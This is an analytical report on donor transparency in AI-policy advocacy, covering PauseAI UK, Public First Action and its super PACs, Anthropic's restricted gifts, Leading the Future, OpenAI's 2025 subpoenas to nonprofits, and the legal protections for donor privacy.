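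The most direct way to address doubts about the board is to **let an outside auditor see the names**. An ordinary audit wouldn't be enough, because it mainly tests whether the figures are right. The group would have to hire an accountant with no ties to the movement to make specific checks and publish the findings. For Marsh's gift, the accountant could confirm that the payment came from her account, her file contained answers to every question, the gift had no conditions and the board had approved it. The published findings could also include the largest anonymous donor's share of income and the number of gifts the board had refused or returned.

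Like the board, the accountant might miss a false answer about a third party, unless they also asked for evidence of where the money came from. The fee would be a noticeable expense for a group with a £100,000 budget, though several small groups could share one reviewer.

No AI safety group appears to have arranged such a review. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, comes a little closer to involving an outsider. Its *Donation refusal policy* commits it to tell the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, about any anonymous donation of £25,000 or more. Full Fact also keeps records of its checks on donors, and its trustees review the policy at least every two years. Because of its political work, PauseAI UK is not a registered charity, so it would have to find and pay its own outside reviewer. It does promise to publish any change to its donor policy before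 the change takes effect, which at least lets supporters object if the board decides to loosen its checks on donors.

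## Undisclosed donors behind election spending

PauseAI UK keeps some donors' names private but publicly explains why. Public First Action, a far richer American group that spends some of its donors' money on elections, has a general policy of not commenting on its donors.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead the group. It finances three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Carson also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which names several of its donors on its website, so he has helped run two groups with quite different policies on donor disclosure.

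The super PACs' reports list only the nonprofit as the source of the money it gives them, so readers have to use other evidence to work out who the original donors were.

### Anthropic's $20 million

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. The company complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organizations. It did not say whether the donation could be used for election advertising. Bloomberg, The Washington Post and the AI publication Transformer assumed that it could.

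Two months later, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, neither the company nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction.

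The silence probably helped Public First Action. The group could not spend any of the gift on campaigns, but Transformer argues that Anthropic's apparent backing made it look like a credible match for Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter regulation. That may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who feared losing an election if they supported AI rules.

Readers knew the donor, the amount and the month, but misunderstood the gift because nobody had told them about the restriction. A donor page that lists only those three facts could cause the same misunderstanding about other restricted gifts.

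### The donors who are still unnamed

Transformer reviewed filings for the first quarter of 2026 and found that Public First Action had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed. If Anthropic's money could not go to the super PACs, all of that money came from people or organizations the public could not identify.

Readers can retrace the figure using Citation Needed's *Public First*, which lists contributions to the network. It shows seven transfers from Public First Action between December 24 and February 24, totaling $5.55 million. All but $50,000 of that moved between February 17 and 24, less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The super PACs were active in early March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, which could explain the timing. The timing also fits the suspicion that a large gift for other purposes made the group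 more willing to spend its remaining money on campaigns.

By then, six people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names were on the public record. The largest donor of them was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

Public First Action's undisclosed income kept growing. At the end of June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A source told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by then (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Subtracting Anthropic's earlier gift leaves at least $60 million from other donors.

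It is unclear whether the $80 million includes gifts made directly to the super PACs. Transformer asked the same question about an earlier total of nearly $50 million and got no answer. Named donors gave about $4.3 million of the direct gifts on Citation Needed's list, which also includes an $85,000 contributor identified only as "Redacted". Even if the $80 million includes all the direct gifts, more than $55 million came from donors the group has not named.

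It emerged in July that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given $1 million to Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action. This time the company openly stated that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. In April, its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections.

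Anthropic's restriction applies to the company's money, but its staff can still give their own. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 from Amodei and five other Anthropic employees, nearly three quarters of all the money from named donors.

### Adding up the transfers

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, uses later figures from the super PACs' filings. These figures allow a more complete total.

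| Recipient | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | Not applicable |
| Total | $24.3 million | $4.3 million |

Public First Action therefore put $24.3 million into the super PACs. None of it was Anthropic's, provided that the group kept to the restriction.

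Adding the $4.3 million to that total would count the same dollars twice, as with regrants, because Public First PAC passed nearly all the money it raised to the other two super PACs. It would also be wrong to treat the $4.3 million as undisclosed. Only $1 million of Public First PAC's money came from the nonprofit, so at least $3.3 million of what it passed on came from other donors, most of whom it names in its reports.

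Readers can trace a transfer between super PACs by checking one more report. Jobs and Democracy PAC's report lists Public First PAC as a donor, and Public First PAC's report lists Amodei. Readers can't trace the $15.4 million from Public First Action this way because there is no further report to check.

By Citation Needed's count, named donors had given the network about $4.3 million. The $24.3 million that came through the nonprofit was therefore 85% of the total outside money, which was about $28.6 million. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Citation Needed's list lags behind the filings and may be missing some named donors.

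According to Citation Needed, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million of the network's $23.3 million in campaign spending to support Alex Bores, the New York legislator who lost a congressional primary in June. Public records mostly list Public First Action as the funder of that effort.

### How restricted money can help pay for elections

A restricted gift can support election spending even if none of it goes to a campaign. If Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend other donations, which it might otherwise have needed for education, on elections.

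Tax law strengthens this effect. A 501(c)(4) cannot have election work as its primary activity, and lawyers have usually taken this to mean that less than half of its spending can go to elections. Transformer says Public First Action may have to stay well below half.

Suppose a group raises $60 million with no restrictions and plans to spend it all. It can put just under $30 million into elections and must spend the rest on other things, such as public education. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, the group has $100 million to spend and can put almost $50 million into elections, all of it from the original donors. The company's gift lets the group spend about $20 million more on elections while fully honoring the restriction.

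Those totals resemble Public First Action's: more than $80 million by the end of June and another $20 million in July, with $40 million of the total from Anthropic. But the group has not revealed how much of its money may go to elections. Its $24.3 million in election spending would fit under the limit in the example even without Anthropic's gifts, so they may not have been needed to make that spending legal. They would still have covered education costs that other donors would otherwise have had to pay.

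The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran ads telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer points out that the tax rules may not treat such ads as political activity, because they don't tell anyone how to vote. A donor who wants to stay out of elections should specify whether the group may use the gift for ads that praise a candidate by name.

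Writers still treat the network as Anthropic's. Citation Needed's list describes it as "funded chiefly" by the company. In September, Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter campaign finance laws, included Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates". Public First Action won't name its other large donors, so Anthropic gets the credit or blame for campaigns that it says its money cannot fund.

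### Reports filed after the election

The $24.3 million is a minimum, because Koltai's article appeared the day before the election and relied on earlier filings. Contributions received between October 15 and November 23 belong in reports due on December 3. Large sums can move in those weeks. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, took in $9.9 million and paid out $170.7 million over the period, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

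Public First's late spending started much lower. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, puts its spending on general election races at $1.1 million by October 26, nearly all of it in the preceding few days. If Public First Action sent its super PACs more money after mid-October, their December reports would add to the total but would again list only the nonprofit as the donor.

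After most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First can reasonably say that its opponents' money failed to buy the result, but most of its own donors are unknown, which makes it harder to present the outcome as a victory over wealthy interests.

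### Should a group that demands transparency name its donors?

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer argues that a group that demands openness from AI companies should also be open itself.

Transformer accepts that a 501(c)(4) may not need to disclose who pays for its events and polling. But it objects to the transfers to super PACs, because the donors would have had to reveal their names if they had given directly.

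Cohen, who gave under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but it can still draw legal challenges. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on Democratic super PACs that received at least $26 million through a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier, which is now the subject of a federal complaint. The practice was less common in AI politics. When Transformer looked in April, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) it found sending money to super PACs.

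Public First Action could better defend withholding its donors' names by arguing that it cannot afford to lose donors while its opponents raise far more. Some supporters may have good reasons to fear being named, and a group that disclosed alone would be at a disadvantage. But its main opponent, Leading the Future, names the donors to its super PACs, so Public First Action would not be disclosing alone, although it might still lose money by naming its donors.

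The other reply is that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, a point Transformer largely concedes. Openness about AI models helps people judge whether they are dangerous, while campaign finance rules are meant to prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to influence them. A person can consistently support one without the other, just as someone can support both ingredient labels on food and a secret ballot.

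That largely answers the charge of hypocrisy, but voters still have reasons to want the names. If the unnamed donors are mostly people who worry about AI and have no stake in the industry, the money fits the group's description of itself. If many of them own Anthropic shares, people with a stake in one AI company are helping to choose the legislators who will regulate its rivals.

Anthropic argues that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, so even those donors would not necessarily be seeking an advantage. Anthropic employees gave a large share of the named money, which is a reason to ask how much of the unnamed money comes from people with a stake in AI companies, though the donors who agreed to be named may not be typical. Public First Action could help answer that by publishing percentages like Transluce's for the employees and shareholders of each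 AI company.

The ads' content is another reason to want disclosure. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the two networks' ads often did not mention AI. The ads appealed to supporters or critics of Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, Defending Our Values PAC promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy PAC promoted the Democrat Colin Allred. When an ad doesn't mention AI, voters can't tell from its content that AI policy is the reason for it, so they depend more on information about the sponsor.

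The simplest change would be for Public First Action to stop giving to its super PACs and ask people who want to fund campaigns to donate to the super PACs directly, as Cohen and Amodei did. This would lose some contributions from people who insist on anonymity. Since about 85% of the super PACs' money has come through the nonprofit, spending could fall sharply even if only a modest share of donors refused.

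### Leading the Future's donors and vendors

Leading the Future's central organization is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors, and it has few large ones. Koltai traces $125 million to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The firm and its two founders supplied all $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

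Leading the Future passes much of its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received $20 million by the time of Koltai's article. These transfers create the same risk of counting money twice, but readers can trace the money to a named person or firm.

A donor's name does not always show whose interests a gift serves. Transformer notes that the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Anthropic can similarly distance itself from Amodei's $1 million gift. Perplexity, an AI company, may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but it is connected to a $100,000 gift from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

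Leading the Future also finances Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the group's plan to spend at least $10 million on ads promoting federal AI rules over separate state laws. According to Transformer, Build American AI almost certainly has donors besides Leading the Future, but is not the network's main tool for influencing elections.

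Leading the Future sends money from named donors to a nonprofit whose other donors are undisclosed, while Public First Action collects money from undisclosed donors and sends it to super PACs. Public First Action's arrangement therefore hides more about who paid for a campaign ad.

Leading the Future's network faces a different complaint, about where its money goes. Bot Mutiny cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The super PAC American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big, another super PAC, reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. This arrangement conceals who did the work, not who donated, because the companies received money from the super PACs rather than giving it to them.

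Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, it points out that the two companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads. At the time of the complaint, the companies had received 94.4% of American Mission's spending and 96.8% of Think Big's. Campaign Legal Center argues that new companies with no public profile could not have provided such a wide range of services themselves, and that the law requires the super PACs to name the subcontractors who did. It suspects that those subcontractors did not want their work for an unpopular cause to become known.

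Leading the Future has called its tactics legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it lacked a quorum. If the allegation is correct, the network broke a disclosure rule, while Public First Action's refusal to name donors appears lawful. But an unnamed advertising contractor usually has much less influence over a campaign's aims than an unnamed donor.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that received more than $215,000 from OpenAI employees, is a newer supporter of AI regulation. Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) describes its backers as tech employees, labor unions and parents. In October the group began campaigning against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails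 Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

The group also combines a super PAC with a 501(c)(4). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives a combined total of $11.7 million for the two. Only the super PAC has to name its donors, so that total is a poor guide to how much of the money is traceable. The group should publish a separate figure for each organization.

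The group's first weeks show why the separation matters. The Next Web reported that it had about $5 million available when it launched, but Axios found that the super PAC reported less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June. It had put $250,000 behind Bores. The rest might have been unpaid pledges, other spending or money held elsewhere, but a reader could not tell which from those two figures.

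Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against AI super PACs, commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate known to have help from an AI super PAC. The group had a stake in the result, and people often overstate how much a single fact would affect their vote. The same reaction could also hurt groups that favor regulation if voters learned that AI company employees were funding them.

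### Proposed disclosure laws

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that make money easier to follow, and enforceable limits on cooperation between candidates and the outside groups that support them. Transformer reports, for example, that a watchdog warned that DREAM NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, had ties to his campaign close enough to suggest possible illegal coordination. Campaign Legal Center also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets corporations and wealthy people spend unlimited amounts on elections.

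Only the transparency rules would directly identify Public First Action's donors. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill summary from Senator Whitehouse's office, shows how such rules might work. The bill would require any organization that spends more than $10,000 on elections to promptly disclose every donor who gave it more than $10,000. It would also stop groups from hiding the original source of money by transferring it between organizations, and it would require political ads to identify their sponsor's top funders.

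A group could limit this disclosure by paying for all its election work from a separate fund, because it would then have to name only the donors to that fund. The bill's effects would vary considerably across the donors and payments discussed here.

| Donor or payment | Public now? | Likely result under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who gave $1 million that Public First Action sent to a super PAC | No | Named |
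| Anthropic, for its restricted gifts | Yes, by its own choice | No duty to name it if the group uses a separate election fund |
| Amodei, for his $1 million to Public First PAC | Yes | Still named |
| Donor who gives Build American AI $1 million for issue advertising | No | Depends on whether the ads promote or attack candidates |
| Contractor paid through a Delaware company | No | No clear change |

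The separate fund would protect people who support a group's research or education but don't want to be involved in elections. However, it would not solve the problem of restricted money. A donor could pay for all of a group's education work, freeing other people's money for the election fund, without appearing on the fund's donor list.

Such rules would probably stand up in court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Supreme Court voted eight to one for disclosure in *Citizens United*. Getting the rules through Congress is harder, and earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act have failed since 2010. The FEC would also need enough members to enforce a new law.

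Public First Action could set up a separate election fund without waiting for Congress, tell prospective donors that it will publish their names, and use only that fund to support its super PACs. People who had already given on the understanding that their names would stay private could remain anonymous, as long as the group spent their money on other work.

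## Answering demands for donor records

Public First Action can decline to comment when a reporter asks about its donors, but a group can't safely ignore a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, and asked many of them to identify everyone who had ever funded them.

In a federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can issue a subpoena to an outsider without asking a judge. The recipient can answer in full or send written objections, usually within 14 days. If it objects, it doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order it. It can also ask the judge to cancel the subpoena, which usually costs more. Whichever it chooses, it can publicly deny the particular link its opponent suspects, or publish the demand so that others can assess it.

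### What OpenAI asked for

The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. He was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims that April, and in August a judge ruled that Musk had to face them. The counterclaims concerned his press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid" for OpenAI's assets, according to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*. OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to look for evidence that Musk was secretly behind some of the attacks on it.

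Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified the seven recipients who had come forward: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and Ekō, which runs petitions against corporations.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced them in a post hostile to the company. Five concerned contact with Musk, and some of those also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three had no such limits:

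- documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, with the identity of each donor and the amount and date of each gift
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or possible changes to them
- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency that Encode was working to pass

OpenAI also asked The Midas Project for every funding source, with dates and amounts, and for documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

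Johnston's sources had more to lose than most of his donors. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Even if Johnston had been willing to name every donor, he could not have answered the whole subpoena without exposing those sources.

### OpenAI's case

Kwon argued that Encode had brought itself into the lawsuit by being one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and that its funding was not "fully disclosed". He wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was paying for Encode's work on the lawsuit and SB 53, and that a group with no relevant documents could simply say so. He defended the word "all" as standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down.

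Ann O'Leary asked whether any of the critics' funders, not just Musk, had stakes in competitors. A company facing a well-funded campaign has an understandable interest in the answer, as do the legislators the campaign lobbies.

OpenAI's suspicion of Musk also had some basis. OpenAI now has a web page about him that cites reports of a smear campaign run by Musk and his intermediaries and evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The company is not a neutral source, but a jury found against Musk in one of his lawsuits, and the court affirmed the verdict. The page does not mention any of the seven nonprofits.

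The weakest part of OpenAI's case was treating opposition to the restructuring as evidence of funding from Musk. Many people who worried about AI safety opposed the restructuring for their own reasons. Encode (2024) had argued that it would undermine OpenAI's commitment to public safety, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton supported Encode's brief. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) also supported only the part of Musk's request that would have blocked the restructuring. An amicus brief gives an outsider's view of a case, and filing one does not make the filer a party.

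Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, added that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed amicus briefs in the case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not neutral either, since he had worked with several of the groups on one of those campaigns. But his point undercuts Kwon's argument that groups faced questions because they had filed briefs.

OpenAI suspected that CANI was connected to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, partly because the group's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The name was a coincidence. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" for hiding an opponent's true identity.

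### What was already public

Kwon was right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page replied that Encode's amicus brief included funding information, and he thought that was all OpenAI needed. But the funding statement in an amicus brief usually covers only who paid for the brief, not the organization's donors. Encode's current donor page is undated, so we can't tell from it what OpenAI could have read there in August 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had at least published its 2024 recommendation of $50,000 for Encode.

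The record for The Midas Project was better. Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax return and seen that it raised less than $75,000 in the previous year. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also published its 2024 recommendation of $31,000 for the group. If that money arrived in the year covered by the return, the source of at least 41% of the group's income was public (31,000 ÷ 75,000). Neither document could rule out a large gift in 2025, because the return for that year was not yet due.

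Kwon also described The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston answered that it had existed for 19 months, according to Futurism. That puts its founding at about March 2024, weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing, but a group's founding date is very weak evidence of who funds it.

Both groups denied taking money from Musk, and nothing public contradicts them. But their denials did not answer O'Leary's broader question. Jaan Tallinn, one of Encode's major supporters, had invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that OpenAI's requests did not name.

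Encode's links to the Future of Life Institute slightly complicate the denial. OpenAI asked about gifts Musk had made "directly or indirectly". The institute funds Encode, and Musk was one of the institute's early donors. Calling Encode Musk-funded would overstate the connection, but a group denying such funding should state whether the denial covers money that came through other organizations.

A group in Encode's position could publish a statement like this, with its own figures: "We have received no money from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or their companies and foundations, either directly or, as far as we know, through anyone else. Donors who own shares in AI companies, mostly Anthropic, supplied 35% of our income last year." The first sentence would deal with the lawsuit. The second would give O'Leary most of what she said she wanted, without naming any individual donor.

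### How the groups replied

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that the group had refused to hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it. "They have not said anything since," he added. Kwon similarly wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

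OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted Encode's refusal without asking a judge to overrule it. The objection worked, but it left no ruling that another group could cite. Calvin estimated that it would have cost the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars if lawyers hadn't represented Encode for free.

Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he didn't have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. As of October, he had not handed over the full set of documents. He wrote publicly that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him.

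Ekō and the other recipients said the subpoenas were overly broad and appeared to be legal intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation received one even though it had already answered OpenAI's main question. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, told Field that staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. A truthful denial may satisfy reporters and legislators, but an opponent who doubts it can still demand evidence.

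#### The court's view of OpenAI's requests

Calvin and others cited criticism from a judge as support for the nonprofits. In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid for the company said the court was reconsidering "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on August 29 that a magistrate judge had put off further discovery on the $97.4 billion bid and any part Meta had played in it.

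The ruling suggests that the court thought OpenAI was asking for too much. But it concerned evidence about Musk and Meta, and it didn't decide whether a nonprofit had to name its donors. It also didn't stop OpenAI's subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute received one on October 2, more than a month after the ruling.

#### Publishing the demand

Calvin waited to publish his account until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's October 10 posts by writing that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his career by doing so. Kwon did not apologize, but he published the requests, which showed that OpenAI had asked for every document about a bill that was still before the legislature at the time.

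Publicity helped the nonprofits in that argument but did not necessarily advance their cause. Bell complained that the press was covering the subpoenas instead of what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets in the restructuring.

#### The insurance problem

When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project after receiving the subpoenas, every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Field reported only Johnston's account.

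Futurism attributes insurers' refusals to news coverage of the dispute, so speaking out may have made insurance harder to get. But even without that publicity, an insurer could reasonably have asked about existing legal disputes, and Johnston would have had to mention the subpoenas. Because insurers are generally wary of a dispute that has already begun, a group that plans to confront a rich company should try to get insured before the campaign starts.

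The demand harmed the Midas Project even though the group had little money and had done nothing that OpenAI could show was improper. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying would require extensive searches, and that fighting the subpoenas in court could cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

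### The First Amendment privilege

A group that objects to naming its supporters can rely on a constitutional privilege that grew out of *NAACP v. Alabama*. The privilege applies even in lawsuits between private parties, because a judge's order to disclose the names is an act of government.

The leading case in California's federal courts is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), in which opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage sought internal messages from the campaign that had passed it. The appeals court set a two-step test. A group resisting disclosure must first give some evidence that disclosure would discourage people from supporting it, for example by exposing them to harassment. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant to its case and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with the group's work.

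No judge applied this test to Encode's subpoena, but it would probably have treated the requests very differently.

| Request to Encode | Relevance to OpenAI's claims against Musk | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk's gifts to Encode | High | Encode would have to answer |
| Musk's role in founding Encode | High | Encode would have to answer |
| Every donor, with amounts and dates | Low for donors with no tie to Musk | Judge narrows or rejects it |
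| All documents about OpenAI's governance | Low for most of them | Judge narrows or rejects it |
| All documents about SB 53 | Low for most of them | Judge narrows or rejects it |

Encode would have had a particularly good reason to withhold some donors' names. Its donors include staff at the leading AI companies, so a full answer could have revealed to OpenAI which of its employees were funding one of its critics.

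A group claiming the privilege has to support its claim with evidence, such as sworn statements from donors who would stop giving. A general statement that donors value their privacy may not be enough. The group would also find it hard to argue that naming a foundation would frighten it away if the foundation already publishes the grant.

A judge can also order disclosure under restrictions, such as letting only OpenAI's outside lawyers see the names. That would reduce the risk to an OpenAI employee who had donated, though it might not reassure someone who feared a leak. The *Perry* decision protected private messages within a campaign, so a group would find it harder to protect its emails to a legislator's office than its own staff's discussions of strategy.

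Whether donors' names are relevant can also change. If OpenAI had found a payment from one of Musk's companies to a subpoenaed group, a judge would have been much more likely to order the group to hand over records of that payment and others like it. Page criticized the subpoenas but accepted that OpenAI had a right to relevant evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. He denied that anyone has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

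### Demands from state officials

A state attorney general can also demand a group's donors. In April 2026 the Supreme Court made such demands easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. The Court unanimously found that the subpoena injured the group even before a court had enforced it, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*).

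First Choice could therefore go to federal court without waiting for a state court to order compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to a lower court for further proceedings and did not cancel the subpoena. The case concerned a state official's demand, but a nonprofit facing a company's subpoena could still use the Court's reasoning about frightened donors to support the first step of the *Perry* test.

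That October, a federal judge in West Virginia barred the state's attorney general for 14 days from enforcing subpoenas against two environmental groups, 350.org and the West Virginia Rivers Coalition (order quoted in Reason, *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits*, 2026). The subpoenas demanded ten years of files, including the names of the groups' funders and how much each had given. The judge found that the groups were likely to win their claim that the demands violated their freedom of association.

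The attorney general had already withdrawn the demand for funders' names, but he still wanted to know which organizations the two groups had paid, which coalitions they had joined and who served on their boards. Like The Midas Project, the groups would have had to reveal much of their political work even without naming a donor. The Rivers Coalition won the order even though it does not publish its funders.

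### Demands from Congress and federal agencies

Courts have sometimes protected groups from legislators' demands as well. In *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963), a state committee was looking for Communists in the NAACP's Miami branch, and the branch's president refused to bring its membership records to a hearing. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not shown a substantial connection between the branch and Communist activity.

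A group has less protection if Congress demands its records from someone else. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffeehouses for soldiers during the Vietnam War. The group objected that the records would identify its donors. The Court refused to block the subpoena because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. Since the demand went to the bank, the group could not refuse and defend itself later, as the NAACP's branch president had done. An advocacy group's bank, payment processor or fiscal sponsor could face the same kind of demand.

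The main known official challenge to an AI safety group's foreign ties was a letter Senator Ted Cruz sent to the attorney general in November 2024. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether GovAI, which is based in Britain, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do certain political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or individual to register with the Justice Department and report their income from that work.

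GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, is American, which makes it harder to portray the group as a channel for foreign money. But that does not settle whether the group's representatives must legally register, because a foreign nonprofit can itself be the "foreign principal" they represent. Groups based in Britain or the Netherlands that campaign in Washington should get legal advice on this even if all their donors are American.

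No congressional, Justice Department or tax inquiry specifically into AI safety groups' funders appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. There could still be one, because the Justice Department often doesn't confirm its investigations and the law generally bars the IRS from revealing that it is examining a nonprofit.

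## Whether disclosure changes press coverage or legislators' trust

Groups that name their donors usually hope reporters will be less suspicious of them and legislators will trust them more. Nobody appears to have tested whether disclosure has either effect for AI safety groups.

The best evidence would come from a group that changed its policy on a known date. A researcher could collect the news stories about it from the year before and the year after, and count how many called its funding hidden. Coverage of the whole movement might have shifted in the meantime, so the researcher would also need a similar group that kept its old policy. Suppose such stories fell from 40% to 25% of coverage for the first group and from 35% to 30% for the second. The estimated effect of disclosure would be:

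(40 − 25) − (35 − 30) = 10 percentage points

To measure legislators' trust, a researcher could count meetings granted, invitations to testify and proposals that end up in bills. If no group had changed its disclosure policy, the next best option would be to compare otherwise similar groups with different policies.

### Three groups in the press

PauseAI publishes donors' names and the amounts they gave, Encode publishes only names, and Public First Action publishes no donor list. If disclosure affects press coverage, reporters would likely describe the three groups differently.

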